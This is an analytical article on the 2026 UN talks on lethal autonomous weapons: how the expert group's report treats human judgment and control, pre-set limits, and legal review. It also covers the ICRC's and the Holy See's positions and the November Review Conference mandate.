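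The characterization also allows one kind of judgment to be made in advance. The chair's recorded understanding implies that a weapon falls outside the text if it attacks only a particular formation its users have identified. The users have already decided that this formation is worth attacking, even if the weapon selects which tank to hit first.

This is reasonable for ten tanks on a road. It is less reasonable if a "formation" can be a brigade whose vehicles are scattered through a city, because the civilians near each vehicle would differ. The chair's example doesn't show how large or dispersed a group can be before the weapon's users are in effect choosing a category of targets.

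### Control and human judgment

The December 2025 draft, *Rolling Text* (CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS, 2025), referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates describing the adopted version mostly spoke of "control and human judgment". The chair summarized the clause as requiring both, to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. Italy told the September meeting that people exercise control and judgment "directly or indirectly".

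An operator who approves each shot exercises judgment directly. The word "indirectly" seems to cover a commander who sets a limit of one civilian death per tank and then launches the weapon, since it is hard to see what else it could mean. Judgment before launch, as Schmitt and Thurnher describe it, would probably satisfy this clause.

Türkiye interpreted the text in much the same way, saying that the references to control and judgment do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Nobody else asked to speak after this statement, but that is weak evidence that other countries agreed, because it came at the end of a long week.

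Even if control need not be constant, someone may still have to exercise it after launch. The clause is meant to ensure compliance with existing law, and the ICRC interprets that law as requiring people to cancel or suspend an attack that becomes unlawful. A government that accepts this interpretation can cite the clause to argue that a commander who loses contact with his weapon no longer has the necessary control, while one that rejects it can cite the same clause to argue that he exercised enough control when he set the limits.

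The change of word order may matter too. In the December phrase, "human" most naturally applies to both judgment and control, but in the later one it applies only to judgment. Read literally, the later phrase would allow software to provide the control, for example by stopping a strike. Many governments would presumably reject that reading, since France and Peru still spoke of human control after the adoption.

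The clause also treats human judgment as a means of complying with the law. The United States praised the text for explaining why control and judgment are necessary for compliance. Someone who expects machines to eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do could infer that machines will then need less human judgment. The clause offers no support for the view that delegating a killing to a machine is wrong however accurate the machine is. Panama and Cuba regretted that ethical considerations had been among the cuts.

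### Limits on targets, duration and area

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the expert group called in 2023 for limits on the types of targets a weapon attacks and on the duration and scope of its operations. On September 3, 2026, the chair said that one paragraph on measures in the new draft essentially followed the 2023 report, with clarifications to make it operational (session transcript, United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Brazil later said that the adopted report contains a baseline of measures for putting control and judgment into effect, but Panama thought the report lacked guidance on how to apply them.

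People can satisfy limits like those from 2023 before launch, by choosing what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. Deciding how tight the limits must be is harder. Suppose one commander sends a weapon to hunt tanks over 4 square kilometers for 20 minutes, and another sends it over 400 square kilometers for two days. Both have limited the target type, the area and the duration, but the second mission covers 100 times the area for 144 times as long, and only the first commander has much chance of foreseeing what the weapon will encounter.

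The ICRC's test, that every possible strike must be lawful, would rule out the second mission if the area contained civilians whose movements the commander couldn't predict, but a requirement only to set limits would not rule it out.

### What a commander has to understand

An earlier draft of another clause would have required countries to ensure that users understood how a weapon would behave, but the chair thought this was difficult to ensure. His September 3 draft would only have required countries to ensure that the weapon "can be understood". He described the adopted version similarly, as requiring that people can understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

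This clause makes informed judgment before launch possible but does not guarantee it, since a commander who never opened the manual might satisfy the wording as long as the manual was clear. Schmitt and Thurnher's account, however, depends on what the commander actually knows. A commander who hadn't read the manual could also still break existing law if a reasonable commander would have read it.

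Brazil reported that the group had removed references to the weapons' reliability and predictability and to traceability in their use, all of which had appeared in every earlier draft. Armenia had welcomed the safeguards on reliability as late as September 3. The chair had acknowledged that day that some delegations objected to certain terms because the law of war gives them no agreed meaning, which may be why the group removed these references.

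Removing the words weakens the case for judging in advance, though the objection to using them without definitions is fair. A commander cannot weigh strikes he cannot predict. Traceability means being able to reconstruct afterwards why a weapon attacked. Without it, an army may be unable to tell whether a strike that killed ten people resulted from a bad estimate, a generous limit or a software fault, so it won't know which to correct.

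The September 3 draft also dropped a paragraph against countries manufacturing or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The chair said that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Human Rights Watch had already complained in January, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), that an earlier draft's prohibitions largely repeated existing law.

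### Who may change the limits

The group also failed to agree on when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. A software update could raise a weapon's pre-set limit from one civilian death to five, which would change its most important value judgment without altering the hardware. France and the United States both listed the matter as unfinished.

France also said the report omits restrictions on a weapon's changing its own mission parameters. Such restrictions would affect the self-adjusting casualty limits that Schmitt and Thurnher expected. A programmer who specifies that the limit rises from one to two for a group of tanks has made the judgment in advance, but it is much less clear that anyone has made it if the weapon learned from earlier attacks that two is acceptable.

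On the last afternoon, Türkiye said that one paragraph should not prevent a weapon from performing functions within mission parameters a human had authorized in advance. That paragraph may have contained the restriction France later found missing, since negotiators were still working on the text that evening. Either way, governments can argue under the report that a learned change is acceptable if a commander approved the range within which it could occur.

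There was less disagreement about responsibility. In March the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed the draft's statement that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. The chair said that the adopted report contains measures on both. Schmitt and Thurnher would agree as readily as their critics that neither can pass to machines. But that principle doesn't determine how to divide the blame if a commander reasonably relied on a limit that an engineer had set too high.

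### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's own policy, Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023.

The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and its requirement concerns the weapon's design. A weapon that let a commander choose its target area and casualty limit before launch could meet that requirement even if he couldn't approve individual strikes. Under the 2023 revision, a weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop attacking or request further instructions from an operator. This rule resembles Schmitt and Thurnher's "shut-down criteria" and has the same weakness if the battle changes after launch.

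Under the directive, senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised defenses against missiles and other objects, where judgments made in advance work best.

At the talks, the United States has opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough. It can hold this position and still have the directive, since armed forces often adopt policies stricter than the law. But no rule in the law of war explicitly requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The phrase is American policy, and a defense secretary can change it without asking another country. The weakening of the Pentagon's civilian-harm policies in 2025 showed how quickly such policies can change.

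Flexibility also has advantages. A treaty rule requiring a person to approve every shot would ban the automatic modes that protect ships from missiles. But an army can use the same flexible wording to justify a weapon that hunts people in a city, if its own officials find the level of judgment appropriate.

Russia relies even more heavily on national discretion. It told the September meeting that human control is important for complying with the law, but that each country should decide its specific forms and methods. It saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and expected autonomous weapons to bring considerable humanitarian benefits. China was vaguer and supported the continued development of rules within the convention. India wanted to keep discussing the subject and to let countries share their experience of applying the agreed elements.

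### What the Red Cross would add

In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) urged governments not to weaken or narrow the text's characterization of autonomous weapons, because every other provision depends on it. According to its summary of the paper, the ICRC also recommended two rules for a binding agreement. One would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. The other would allow the remaining weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.

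Under the second rule, a weapon would not have to judge how an ordinary vehicle, such as a borrowed civilian truck, was being used. The commander would still have to consider how much civilian harm destroying a tank could justify, unless governments also accepted the ICRC's proposal to keep the weapons away from civilians.

The ban on targeting people directly would cover the Korean gun in automatic mode but not a weapon that hunts tanks, although destroying a tank usually kills its crew. Someone who objects that no person considered the crew members individually will find this distinction unsatisfactory. It is easier to defend on practical grounds, because a crew member who wants to surrender can usually leave the tank, and a sensor can recognize a tank much more reliably than an intention to surrender.

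After the November conference, the ICRC repeated its call to ban autonomous weapons that target people, ban unpredictable ones and restrict the rest, Anews reported. Such a treaty would settle several value judgments. For example, commanders would not have to decide how much doubt should stop a weapon from firing at a distant figure, because the weapon could not lawfully target people at all.

### The Holy See's argument

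The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, takes part in the talks and makes a moral argument that does not depend on how well the weapons work. In his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, Pope Francis wrote that autonomous weapons can never be morally responsible. He described the human capacity for moral judgment as "more than a complex collection of algorithms" and said it cannot be reduced to a program.

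Francis developed the point in a speech to G7 leaders that June. He said that a machine makes a technical choice among possibilities using set criteria or statistical inference, while a person can also decide, which involves wisdom and a practical evaluation of the situation. He concluded that no machine should ever choose to take a human life and called for an eventual ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

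This is a strong objection to software that works out its own moral weights. It is weaker against a limit set in advance, since Schmitt and Thurnher could accept Francis's distinction and say that the commander decides while the weapon only chooses which tank meets his criteria. To reject that answer, the Holy See also has to hold that a person must evaluate the situation in which someone will die, so a general decision about tanks made the day before would not be enough.

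### A rule that varies with the weapon

Two Italian scholars proposed a more definite answer in 2019. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, adapted five levels of human control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses one.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
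4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets within a mission that a person set at activation, and nobody intervenes afterwards.

They would normally require one of the first two levels. Countries could negotiate exceptions, depending on what the weapon attacks, where and how. Level 3 could be enough for targets that planners had chosen in advance. It would also be the minimum for weapons aimed at people where no civilians are present, such as the Korean sentry gun, because someone should check whether the person is surrendering or wounded. Level 4 might be acceptable for purely defensive systems such as Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets fired at Israel.

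They offer no exception for level 5, which describes Harpy and Schmitt and Thurnher's tank-hunting weapon when nobody can contact it. They criticize an earlier Dutch approach that placed human control in the planning of an attack. They accept that this can work for targets planners already know about. But once a weapon is circling an area looking for targets, the country responsible for protecting civilians can no longer influence what happens.

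Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal would settle the question of timing that the 2026 text leaves open, but it may be too strict for some weapons. A mine that attacks only submarines in a closed military area is at level 5, yet it endangers far fewer civilians than a careless officer at level 3 who approves strikes on houses. They could add an exception for such mines, since they reject a single rule for every weapon. They also want operators to have explanations they can understand and training against trusting the machine too much, so that approval involves more than pressing a button.

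### The Review Conference

Governments met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what to do with the expert group's report. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. In October, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, with 163 countries in favor. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted the conference to give negotiators one year to write a binding protocol.

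Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Russia also dragged out the talks to prevent tighter restrictions, according to a Guardian report relayed by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. The convention works by consensus, so a few governments could block what most others wanted.

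The talks ran into the early hours of Saturday, November 21. The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group's mandate is therefore to "elaborate", or develop, an instrument during 2027 and 2028. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

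The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. According to Anews, the group also complained that governments had shut observers out of many of the discussions.

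Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that supported a treaty at the conference, while the Guardian put the number above 100. If all 95 belonged to the convention, they would make up about three-quarters of its 128 members. The figure of 163 comes from the General Assembly resolution, which called for an instrument that need not be a binding treaty, and not every member of the General Assembly belongs to the convention.

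The group's mandate is to address how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, alongside other possible measures. This suits the United States, which prefers to clarify the law, more than it suits governments that want new prohibitions. The group could still produce useful answers about value judgments. For example, it could agree that a commander must be able to recall a weapon when civilians may enter its target area, or that any change to a casualty limit needs a legal review.

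Singapore had warned in September that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if countries with significant autonomous weapons stayed out. Austria thought another round of discussion would resolve nothing, because governments would be forced to settle their differences only if they were working towards a definite outcome. Singapore's warning is a good reason to try to keep the United States and Russia involved, but it also gives both countries a reason to delay for as long as others are willing to wait.

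Supporters of a treaty could take the matter to the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. They could probably get clearer rules there, including a ban on targeting people, but those rules would bind only the countries that joined. South Africa also cautioned in September that separate talks might deepen the divisions. A treaty without the major military powers could still influence which weapons other armies buy and which operations they join. Meanwhile, each government can decide how much judgment its commanders must exercise after launch, subject to what it thinks existing law requires.
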